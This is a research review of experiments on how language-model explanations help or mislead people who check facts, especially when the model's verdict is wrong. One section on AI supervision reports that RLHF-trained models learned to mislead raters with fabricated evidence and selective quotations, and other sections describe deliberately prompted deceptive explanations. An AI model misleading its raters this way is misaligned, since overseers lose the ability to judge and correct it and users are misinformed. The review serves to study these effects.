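# Language model explanations in human fact-checking when the model is wrong

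## Checking a claim with a language model's help

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people increasingly use them to check facts, such as whether a headline is true or a number in an article is right. The reply usually includes a verdict, which is the model's answer that the claim is true or false, and an explanation, which gives the model's reasons for that verdict. Experiments have found that these explanations often help people when the verdict is right, but can leave them worse off than having no help when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using 80 crowdworkers and explanations from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time.

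### The task and the kinds of aid

In a typical experiment the participant, most often someone who does paid studies online, reads a short claim that the researchers already know to be true or false. The participant then picks "true" or "false", or rates on a scale how strongly they believe the claim, and often adds a confidence rating. Researchers tend to choose claims that few people could settle from memory, because someone who already knows the answer has no use for the aid. What differs between conditions is the material next to the claim:

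- nothing, which shows how people do on their own;
- a bare verdict, with no reasons;
- a verdict with an explanation;
- retrieved passages, meaning source text that a search system has found, for instance paragraphs from Wikipedia;
- a two-sided explanation, which puts arguments for and against the claim side by side.

Si and colleagues tested all of these except the bare verdict, and added a condition with passages and an explanation together. Without a bare verdict, their comparison of an explanation with no aid can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons given for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the explanation separately. Their 308 participants answered yes-or-no questions with the help of replies that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the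 replies gave only the answer, and half also gave an explanation. No group worked without an answer from the model, so neither study compared all three of no aid, an answer alone, and an answer with an explanation.

Researchers also need wrong verdicts to test. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to check each claim and kept its answers, so the wrong verdicts in that condition were natural errors, made even though the prompt asked for the correct answer. Other researchers, including those who ran a large experiment on news headlines, instruct a model to argue for a verdict they know is wrong. They then compare this "deceptive" explanation with an "honest" one written for the correct verdict. "Deceptive" describes the design of the experiment and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

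With deceptive explanations, a researcher can show the same claim with good reasons to one person and bad reasons to another, and can create as many wrong cases as the statistics require. But a model told to argue for a falsehood may argue differently than when it makes a mistake on its own. Kim and colleagues used prompts that asked why the wrong answer was correct, and judged the resulting texts similar in nature to what GPT-4o produced when they simply asked the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Confirmation bias*. They say a model may or may not argue well for an answer it would not have given, particularly if its training rewarded truthful answers.

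### How a wrong verdict gets a fluent explanation

The way a language model generates text does not tie the fluency of an explanation to the correctness of the verdict. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, without assuming that it describes how the model reached that answer. Once a reply opens with a verdict, or the prompt has named one, text that supports the verdict is a natural continuation, and the model can produce it whether or not good reasons exist. Si and colleagues give three cases where this goes wrong, all with Wikipedia passages in GPT-3.5's prompt.

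A language model can support a false claim by inventing a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the claim was true, it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranked third. He ranked fifth, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct rank when they asked it to explain why the claim was false. A person who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt the number.

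A model can also misread a source. The claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons is true. When asked to refute it, GPT-3.5 pointed to discussions and proposals for future missions, which do exist, and wrongly concluded that more than one spacecraft had already visited.

A model's conclusion may also not follow from the facts it gives. One true claim said, in jokey wording, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then reported that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and lies in a cemetery in the Bronx. These facts are correct, but they contradict the verdict. The model made this error on its own, whereas the Torre and Neptune texts came from prompts to argue for the wrong side. An attentive reader can catch the Hughes mistake from the explanation alone, but needs a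 source to catch the Torre mistake.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models state fabricated content in the same confident language as facts, which makes errors hard to detect. They expect this to get harder as models improve, because the output becomes more convincing while some errors remain. They offer no measurements to support this prediction, but it gives a reason to think that people could still be misled even as error rates fall.

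### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the share of claims that people judge correctly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Sixteen of them measured accuracy, making it the most common measure. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a person told good advice from bad, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well.

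Belief change is how far a person's belief moves after they see the aid. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is the later rating minus the earlier one. Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities and measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) for a probability q. Log-odds give more weight to changes near certainty, so going from 90% to 99% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 59%. The study's 192 participants answered hard two-choice questions in law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The typical probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, a change of 1.33 in log-odds. The change was 1.51 when that answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, so people moved about half as far towards wrong answers. The 0.80 may understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the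 researchers had recorded the model's answer beforehand, and in some conversations GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer instead.

Discernment is the gap between a person's belief in true statements and their belief in false ones. If people rate their belief in true headlines at 60 on average and in false ones at 40, their discernment is 20. An aid that lowers both ratings by ten points makes people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, because discernment is still 20. An experiment that uses only false headlines can measure the drop in belief but not discernment.

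Over-reliance means accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behavior, distinct from the attitude of trust; a person can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of wrong verdicts that people end up repeating, but this includes people who would have made the same mistake without help. A stricter measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person then changes their answer to match. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to apply it only to wrong verdicts, since switching to a correct verdict is desirable.

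Measuring the switch fraction requires one answer before the aid and another after it, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a design. However, ordinary chatbot users seldom commit to an answer before they read the reply, and people who have just written down an opinion may defend it harder. Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues asked for a single answer after the aid, so they had to measure the aid's effect by comparing conditions.

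### Overall accuracy and what it hides

Let p be how often the model's verdict is right, R people's accuracy on the claims where it is right, and W their accuracy on the claims where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy A is then

A = pR + (1 − p)W.

In a true-or-false task, 1 − W is the rate of agreement with wrong verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right on 80% of claims, and that people who read its explanations correctly judge 90% of those claims but only 40% of the claims it gets wrong. Then A = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Their overall accuracy is high, but they do worse than chance on the 20% of claims the model gets wrong. The table compares them with other invented readers.

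| Invented reader | p | R | W | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the explanations | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Accepts every verdict unread | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Has no help | n/a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reads a better model, trusts it more | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The careful reader and the one who accepts everything have the same total. The reader of the better model has the highest total but catches only one wrong verdict in ten. As p rises, W counts for less in the average, so an experiment with a very accurate model can produce excellent results even when participants notice almost none of its errors. Explanations from a poor model can also beat unaided reading on average. If R stays at 0.9 and W at 0.4, they do so whenever the model is right on more than 40% of claims.

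The same pattern appears in real experiments. Kim and colleagues fixed p at 0.5. When the page had no source links, adding an explanation to the bare answer raised R from 67% to 78% and lowered W from 22% to 17%. By the formula, overall accuracy rose from about 44% to about 48%, even though people repeated more of the wrong answers. (Both totals are below chance because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.) In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking with the model, which is still less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

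Overall accuracy depends on p, which researchers choose in many experiments, so the overall accuracy in a study where half the model's verdicts are wrong is a poor guide to accuracy with a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty. R and W carry over better, though not perfectly, since people who see many errors may become warier. Claims that a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so a low W is evidence of harm only when it is lower than the accuracy of unaided people on the same claims.

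### Why it matters for supervising AI

People's judgments of model answers are also used to train and check the models, so W matters beyond the person asking a question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater misled by an explanation rewards the wrong answer and whatever made it persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using language models of 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, 1 −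 W in the formula, rose from 41% to 65% under one reward model and from 47% to 70% under another. Although nobody had instructed the model to mislead, some of its wrong answers now came with more convincingly fabricated evidence, and others with passages picked to suit them or with subtle errors about cause and effect. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in far bigger models, or with raters who have an hour. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), when the checker that supplies the training signal is noisy, accepting wrong answers generally does more damage than rejecting right ones. Recchia and colleagues raise a further difficulty: people checking a system more capable than themselves will often see its answer before judging it, and will have good grounds to expect that it is right.

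## When the model errs by itself: an experiment with 80 crowdworkers

The formula for overall accuracy requires measured values of R and W, readers' accuracy where the model is right and where it is wrong. Si and colleagues measured both for five groups of readers in a study of whether people check claims better with a chatbot's explanation or with the pages a search engine would find. They posted a first version in October 2023 and published the study in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

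### Claims from a guessing game

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of almost 13,000 statements about subjects in Wikipedia. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes the online game used to build it. One player got a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim about it and highlighted the sentences that showed whether the claim was true. Another player saw two claims, only one of them false, and had to spot the false one. That player could win up to 120 points, but lost points as time passed and for each piece of evidence they asked to see. The writers received the lost points, but only if the guess was right. So writers did best with claims that people could judge, but only after reading the evidence. Players guessed wrong 20.4% of the time.

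To see what made claims hard, Eisenschlos and colleagues examined fifty that both people and a trained model had got wrong. About a quarter required the reader to work out dates or the order of events, and another quarter required some other kind of reasoning. In 22%, the writer had disguised the wording, as in the jokey claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes, and 16% contained details that lead a search to the wrong part of Wikipedia.

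The wording of the claims provides few clues about whether they are true. When the researchers trained a model on claims without evidence, it judged 61.9% correctly on FoolMeTwice, compared with 79.1% on FEVER, an older dataset of the same type. In the later experiment, people without help judged 59% correctly, close to the model's score on FoolMeTwice.

Si and colleagues randomly drew 100 true and 100 false claims from those in FoolMeTwice that need at least two Wikipedia sentences to check, on subjects from geography to sport. They chose FoolMeTwice because its claims are hard, which they compare to the contest between people who spread fake news and people who debunk it. The comparison is limited because the false claims get a fact wrong, as Eisenschlos and colleagues note, while misinformation often works through slant or omission.

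### Five groups of sixteen people

Each participant saw only one kind of aid and judged 20 claims, ten true and ten false, in random order. For each claim they chose "true" or "false", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided, while the software recorded how long they took. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and earned at least $14 an hour, with bonuses for especially good work or insightful comments. The instructions discouraged them from looking the claims up. Each group had 16 people, who made 320 judgments in total.

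The unaided group saw only the claim. The passages group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had ranked as most relevant, each about 188 words long. The first paragraph was already open, and participants could click to open the others. The ten paragraphs included every sentence needed to judge the claim for 81.5% of claims, and at least one of those sentences for 93%.

For the explanation group, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 each claim with the same ten paragraphs that the passages group read, and asked whether the claim was true on that evidence, with a short explanation. The explanation group read this one-paragraph reply instead of the ten paragraphs. The researchers read the replies and compared each verdict with the label in FoolMeTwice. GPT-3.5 was right on 78.0% of the claims. Without the paragraphs it had been right on 59.5%, which is not much better than chance,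 since half the claims are false.

Another group saw a two-sided explanation. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the claim was true, asked it separately to explain why the claim was false, and showed the two texts side by side. The last group saw the ten paragraphs and the ordinary explanation, in which GPT-3.5 now cited the paragraphs.

### Equal accuracy in less than half the time

People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Both kinds of help clearly improved accuracy. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, was 0.0018 for passages and 0.00015 for explanations. The one-point difference between passages and explanations could easily be due to chance.

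People took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation, or about 51 and 20 minutes for a set of 20 claims. Ten paragraphs come to nearly 1,900 words, more than most people can read in two and a half minutes, so the passages group must have skimmed or stopped early.

GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so someone who copied its every verdict without reading the explanations would have expected to score 78%, four points more than the people who read them. A busy reader would therefore do better to copy the verdicts, even though the figures above favor explanations. Within the explanation group, people who spent more time per claim tended to be less accurate (r = −0.539). Si and colleagues describe the link between time and accuracy as weak throughout, but that is true only of the other four groups, where r was between −0.18 and 0.15. Sixteen people are too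 few to make much of one correlation, but a negative one is what we would expect if agreeing quickly with the model led to more correct answers than deliberating.

### Where GPT-3.5 was wrong

The researchers then sorted all judgments by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict on that claim. They did this for every group, including those who never saw that explanation, so they could compare the groups on the same kinds of claims.

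| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it judged 35% of the claims correctly, which is worse than guessing and 14 points worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so there is no sign that they noticed a problem and slowed down. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

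The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for the other groups, which explains some of the drop from 87% to 35%. Accuracy fell from 61% to 49% in the unaided group and from 79% to 54% in the passages group. Without help, 51% of answers matched GPT-3.5's wrong verdict, and reading the explanation raised that to 65%. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got right, the explanation raised agreement from 61% to 87%. Wrong explanations therefore shifted answers about half as much as right ones (14 points against 26), which is close to the ratio that Recchia and colleagues found for shifts in belief after a conversation with GPT-3.5.

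The readers rejected 35% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones. But people given passages did better at telling the two apart. Without knowing GPT-3.5's verdict, they gave the opposite answer on 54% of the claims it got wrong and 21% of those it got right.

A lack of evidence explains only some of GPT-3.5's mistakes. It was right on 80.4% of claims when the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence and on 67.6% when they didn't, which gives 32 wrong verdicts with complete evidence and 12 without. The passages group was right on only 54% of the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, even though the paragraphs contained the necessary evidence for most of them. Participants may not have opened the relevant paragraph, or they may have misread it, as GPT-3.5 did.

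The explanation group and the passages group made about the same number of mistakes, but on different claims. By the rates in the table, 14 of every 100 judgments in the explanation group repeated a mistake by GPT-3.5, and another 10 were mistakes on claims it got right. In the passages group, the figures were 10 and 16. When many people consult one model, they will tend to be wrong about the same things, so a second opinion from a friend who used the same chatbot will help less than one from a friend who read the sources.

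### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One of them, the two-sided explanation, raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong (p = 0.009), as they had hoped. It also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims where the ordinary explanation was right (p = 0.008).

The 21-point gain applied to only 22% of the claims, and the 14-point loss to the other 78%. The researchers don't report overall accuracy for this group, but it works out to about 69% from the two rates, lower than with an ordinary explanation or with passages. Two-sided explanations did not beat passages by more than two points in either column of the table.

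The loss makes sense because an ordinary explanation includes the usually correct conclusion that GPT-3.5 drew from the evidence. The two-sided version withholds that conclusion and leaves the reader to judge between two texts from the same source. For example, both texts about Joe Torre cited Wikipedia and gave his total as 2,326 wins, but one ranked him third and the other fifth. Readers could see that the ranking was in dispute but had no way to settle it, and some picked the invented one.

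In 41.8% of the written reasons, people said they had compared the strength of the two arguments. One wrote, "The refutation seems more logically sound," and another thought the supporting text was trying too hard. In 26.9% of the reasons, people said both texts led to the same answer. One false claim was that the only verified original sled prop from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than a hundred thousand dollars. The supporting text called the claim true, but a participant noticed that both texts mentioned more than one sled. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to argue for the wrong verdict, it sometimes gave the correct one instead.

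These failures helped the participants a lot, because when the text for the wrong side contradicts itself or switches sides, the reader learns which side is wrong. For example, the refutation of the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons cited the planet's 14 known moons as evidence against the claim. Readers would not get such hints from a model that can argue competently for either side, so the 56% may be partly due to GPT-3.5's poor arguments. Later studies, including *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), have tried two-sided explanations with newer models.

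### Passages next to the explanation

The other remedy was to show people the ten paragraphs along with the ordinary explanation. This group scored 87% when GPT-3.5 was right, the same as people who saw only the explanation. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation group and 54% for the passages group.

In their introduction, Si and colleagues write that both remedies significantly reduced over-reliance. Their test doesn't support this for the combination, since the rise from 35% to 43% has a p-value of 0.15. The preprint lists this improvement among nine numbered hypotheses and reports that the data did not support it. In the conclusion of the published version, they credit only the two-sided explanation with reducing over-reliance.

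The comparison with passages alone is more worrying, if it holds up. People who had the paragraphs and a wrong explanation did 11 points worse than people who had only the paragraphs. They can't simply have skipped the reading, because they took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passages group, and most wrote that they had based their judgment on the paragraphs. It seems that a wrong explanation can influence how people read the evidence beside it. But the researchers report no test of this difference, and a rough one from the printed averages and standard deviations gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance.

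Si and colleagues call the combination of passages and explanations redundant and inefficient. The criticism is fair about time, but less fair about accuracy. The group's overall accuracy, calculated from the two rates, was about 77%, the highest of the five groups. The group's lead over passages alone on claims that GPT-3.5 got right (87% against 79%) was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Later studies of evidence shown alongside explanations include *Show me the evidence* (2026).

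### How people caught the errors

The written reasons show how some people got the right answer despite a wrong explanation. Among those who saw only the explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the text contradicted itself. For instance, one participant wrote of GPT-3.5's reply about Charles Evans Hughes, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

The 40.7% figure is rough because it represents only about ten answers. Readers judged wrong explanations about 70 times and were correct in 35% of those cases, which left about 25 successes to classify. The finding still makes sense, since these readers had no source to consult. Personal knowledge and guesswork accounted for most of the other successes.

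By contrast, the people who also had the paragraphs relied on them in 63.5% of their successes and on a contradiction in the explanation in 15.9%.

People also rejected explanations that were right. In the explanation group, 46.4% of these mistakes came from personal knowledge or a guess, and 25.0% from poor reasoning in an explanation whose verdict was correct. One participant who had toured Alcatraz falsely remembered a music room where well-behaved inmates could play. Seeing the evidence didn't always prevent such mistakes. For the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, GPT-3.5 generated an explanation that listed nine tours from the paragraphs and concluded that the evidence did not support eleven. A participant who had both the paragraphs and this explanation wrote that the articles mentioned only a couple of tours, but still judged the claim to be true.

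People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and people with any kind of help averaged above 0.6 on judgments that were wrong. The two groups with passages were more confident than the two groups with only GPT-3.5's text, both when they were right and when they were wrong. People trusted the explanations enough to follow them, but were a little less sure afterwards than people who had read the sources.

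### How firm the numbers are

The finding that explanations help on average is secure, but the finding that wrong explanations leave people worse off than no help is much less so, because each group was small. In each group, 16 people made about 70 judgments on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, or four or five each. Individual scores varied widely around the 35% average, with a standard deviation of 22 points, and the margin of error puts the true average between about 23% and 47%.

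In a caption, Si and colleagues describe the 35% as significantly lower than the unaided group's 49%, but they report no test of this comparison. A two-sided test reconstructed from the averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.10, and a one-sided test for harm gives about 0.05. The evidence for a gap between the 35% and the passages group's 54% is stronger, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

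Si and colleagues say that they used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many, but their printed p-values match one-sided tests without any correction. Correcting for nine hypotheses would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0056. The benefits of passages and explanations over no help would still be significant, but the two results for two-sided explanations, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.008, would not.

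Both versions of the paper also give the product of 20 claims, 16 people and 5 groups as 1,500 judgments, when it is 1,600. Si and colleagues don't mention any missing data, so this is probably an arithmetic error, and it has no visible effect on the results.

Errors in FoolMeTwice itself could matter more. Of the fifty hard claims that Eisenschlos and colleagues examined, two had the wrong label, and two more lacked evidence needed to judge them. One of their printed examples counts as true the claim that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin, because he had married his cousin. Strictly, that child is a first cousin once removed, so a model could reasonably call the claim false. Claims like this will tend to be among the 44 that GPT-3.5 "got wrong", where a reader who sensibly follows the model loses a point. A handful of them would make over-reliance look somewhat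 worse than it was.

The researchers list other limits: a small sample from one website, explanations generated by a single version of GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023, and no measure of how familiar people were with language models. No group saw a verdict without an explanation, so the 14-point loss may come from the verdict as much as from the explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a wrong answer led to a loss of only five points.

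### How accurate the model has to be

The rates in the table make it possible to work out how good a model must be before its explanations beat the alternatives. If p is again the share of claims on which the model is right, and the rates stay as they were, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than passages when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

Explanations gain 8 points on the claims the model gets right and lose 19 on those it gets wrong. If p is the share of claims the model gets right, explanations give a net gain when 0.08p > 0.19(1 − p), which means p > 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. Compared with no help, explanations gain 26 points and lose 14, so they give a net gain when p exceeds 0.14/0.40, or 35%.

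Any useful model will pass the 35% threshold, since random guessing is right half the time. GPT-3.5 passed the harder 70% threshold with Wikipedia paragraphs in its prompt (78%) but would have missed it without them (59.5%).

The next table applies the same calculation to all five groups, for models that are right on 60%, 80% and 95% of claims. The figures are projections from the measured rates, not results.

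| Shown with the claim | Model right on 60% | Model right on 80% | Model right on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Passages | 69% | 74% | 78% |
| Explanation | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| Two-sided explanation | 66% | 70% | 72% |
| Passages and explanation | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Two-sided explanations beat ordinary ones only when the model is right on fewer than 60% of claims. This suggests that they suit questions on which the model is barely better than chance, and that they would be a poor default for an accurate model.

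All this depends on rates that are uncertain even for GPT-3.5. If the true accuracy with wrong explanations is between 23% and 47%, and the other rates are exact, the break-even point against passages is between 79% (at the low end) and 47% (at the high end). The 8-point gain on the claims that GPT-3.5 got right is also uncertain, since a difference of that size between groups of 16 could easily be chance. If the true gain is zero, explanations never overtake passages on accuracy and only save time.

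It is also unclear what p would be for a newer model. In *SUCEA*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on another 200 claims from FoolMeTwice. With ordinary retrieval it was right on 67.5%, below both the break-even point and GPT-3.5's 78%. When the researchers had the model split each claim into parts and reword them for a second search, it was right on 75.0%. The scores are probably lower because the search system placed a relevant paragraph among the top ten for only 47.5% of claims, compared with 93% in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The samples also differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that on claims like these, the break-even point depends on the search at least as much as on the model.

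Accuracy can also depend on whether the claim is true. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, was right on 79.4% of false claims but only 52.4% of true ones with ordinary retrieval. Such a model's accuracy would be well below 70% for a user who mostly checks true statements and above 70% for one who mostly checks false statements.

W may fall as models improve. Self-contradictions made up 40.7% of what people caught in 2023, and a better model should contradict itself less. If people accepted the wrong verdict in those cases instead, W would fall from 35% to about 21%, and the break-even point would rise to about 80% against passages and 52% against no help.

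Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer some evidence of such a change. They had language models read the reasoning of seven models on maths and factual questions and judge whether each answer was right. The more accurate models tended to score lower on their measure of how well the reasoning helps a rater judge, mostly because the raters missed more of the wrong answers. In a check with 19 undergraduates on 40 maths problems, the students and the model raters agreed only moderately, and the problems and procedure had little in common with fact-checking. The result makes a lower W plausible for newer models, but it doesn't show how much lower W would be for people who check claims.

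Even if readers given explanations caught none of the model's errors and the other rates stayed the same, they would judge claims more accurately than readers given passages once the model was right on more than about 87% of claims. If the model were right on 95% of claims, these readers would judge 83% correctly, compared with 78% for readers given passages.

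## Deceptive and honest explanations compared on news headlines

No one in the experiment by Si and colleagues saw a verdict without an explanation, so the effect of the explanations remained unclear. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed some people only verdicts and others verdicts with explanations, and deliberately made half of each wrong. They collected about 3,000 ratings from people who had just read a wrong explanation, compared with about 70 in the experiment on natural errors.

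The title also claims that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. That claim is much less certain than the finding about bare verdicts.

### How GPT-3 wrote both explanations

The researchers used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in its "davinci-2" version to generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 news headlines, some true and some false. The prompt contained twelve sample explanations from LIAR-PLUS, a collection of verdicts by journalists at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, followed by a headline and the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". GPT-3 completed the sentence and did not have to judge the headline, because the prompt already gave the verdict.

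A program then ranked these 400 texts, placing highest the explanations closest in meaning to the headline and with the fewest repeated words. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, the researchers independently checked the facts in the top-ranked ones. They also broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion to judge whether the conclusion followed. Finally, they dropped explanations whose truth didn't match that of the headline, and removed others at random to balance the groups. This left 28 headlines, 11 false and 17 true, with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. The two sets of explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

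One false headline was "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". In the honest explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the organization had said nothing about such an event. In the deceptive one, it wrote that Planned Parenthood would launch a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities including Raleigh.

Danry and colleagues say they filtered GPT-3's output to see how deceptive explanations work at their best, and that someone running a disinformation campaign would probably do the same. Their results therefore apply to selected texts, and an ordinary mistake by GPT-3 might persuade less. Some of the honest explanations reached the correct verdict but got details wrong. One called Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was the secretary-general, and another, for a headline about President Biden, reported a fall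 in "the vice president's" approval rating.

### Ratings before and after the AI's reply

The participants were 589 Americans from Prolific, which Si and colleagues also used. Each person rated 20 of the headlines, in random order, on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). They then saw the AI's reply and could revise their rating on a second slider. It started at their first answer, so anyone who did nothing kept their original rating.

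Of the participants, 289 saw only the verdict "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other 300 also saw GPT-3's explanation. About half the verdicts each person saw were wrong. The researchers told participants only afterwards that some of the feedback was "simply deceptive".

### What the verdict did and what the reasons added

The researchers analyzed the ratings with a linear regression, which describes an average as a sum of coefficients. Let T be 1 if the headline is true, D be 1 if the verdict is wrong and E be 1 if the person also saw an explanation, with each being 0 otherwise. The regression then gives the average rating after the AI's reply as

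rating = 1.68 + 1.94T + 0.71D − 0.07E − 1.72TD + 0.22TE + 0.32DE − 0.72TDE.

The average rating is 1.68 for the reference category, a false headline with a correct verdict and no explanation (T, D and E all 0). The other averages are 1.68 plus the coefficients that apply.

| Shown with the headline | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
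| Correct verdict, honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict, deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

The coefficient 0.71 compares belief in a false headline after a wrong bare verdict with belief after a correct one, not after no verdict. The coefficient −1.72 measures how much the effect of a wrong bare verdict on true headlines differs from its effect on false ones, although Danry and colleagues present it as the fall in belief in true headlines. The actual change for true headlines is 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01, which matches the drop from 3.62 to 2.61 in the table.

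The same applies to the two coefficients for explanations, 0.32 and −0.72. On false headlines, adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.32 − 0.07 = 0.25. On true headlines, all four coefficients that contain E apply, and together they lowered belief by 0.25. The paper does not separately test these two differences, although the coefficients 0.32 (p = 0.009) and −0.72 (p = 0.0001) are both significant.

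The explanation added to the harm, but the verdict caused most of it. Among people who saw explanations, ratings of false headlines were 1.03 points higher after a wrong reply than after a correct one. With only a verdict, the gap was 0.71 points. On true headlines, the gaps were 1.41 and 1.01. In both cases, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the gap. The extra quarter of a point is about 6% of the four-point range, similar in size to the five-point loss that Kim and colleagues found. Palod and colleagues also found in 2026 that explanations written after the answer can make wrong answers harder to detect.

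Deceptive explanations reversed people's discernment, so on average they believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. A wrong verdict without an explanation reduced discernment to just above zero.

In the table, an explanation raises discernment by 0.22 when the verdict is right (from 1.94 to 2.16) and lowers it by 0.50 when the verdict is wrong (from 0.22 to −0.28). If the model is right on a share p of headlines, explanations beat bare verdicts on average when 0.22p > 0.50(1 − p), or p is above about 69%. In the experiment p was about 50%, so explanations reduced average discernment from 1.08 to 0.94.

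### The trivia questions and the two versions

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint, describes the same headline experiment and a second group of 610 people who rated trivia statements. The researchers took the statements, such as "Meryl Streep has never won an Academy Award", from a list of quiz questions in *Cosmopolitan* magazine. They again had GPT-3 write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 statements.

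Verdicts without explanations changed people's beliefs more on trivia than on news. Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong one raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding a deceptive explanation to the wrong verdict made no significant difference. Belief in false statements was 0.01 points lower than with the wrong verdict alone (p = 0.94), and belief in true statements was 0.18 points lower (p = 0.19).

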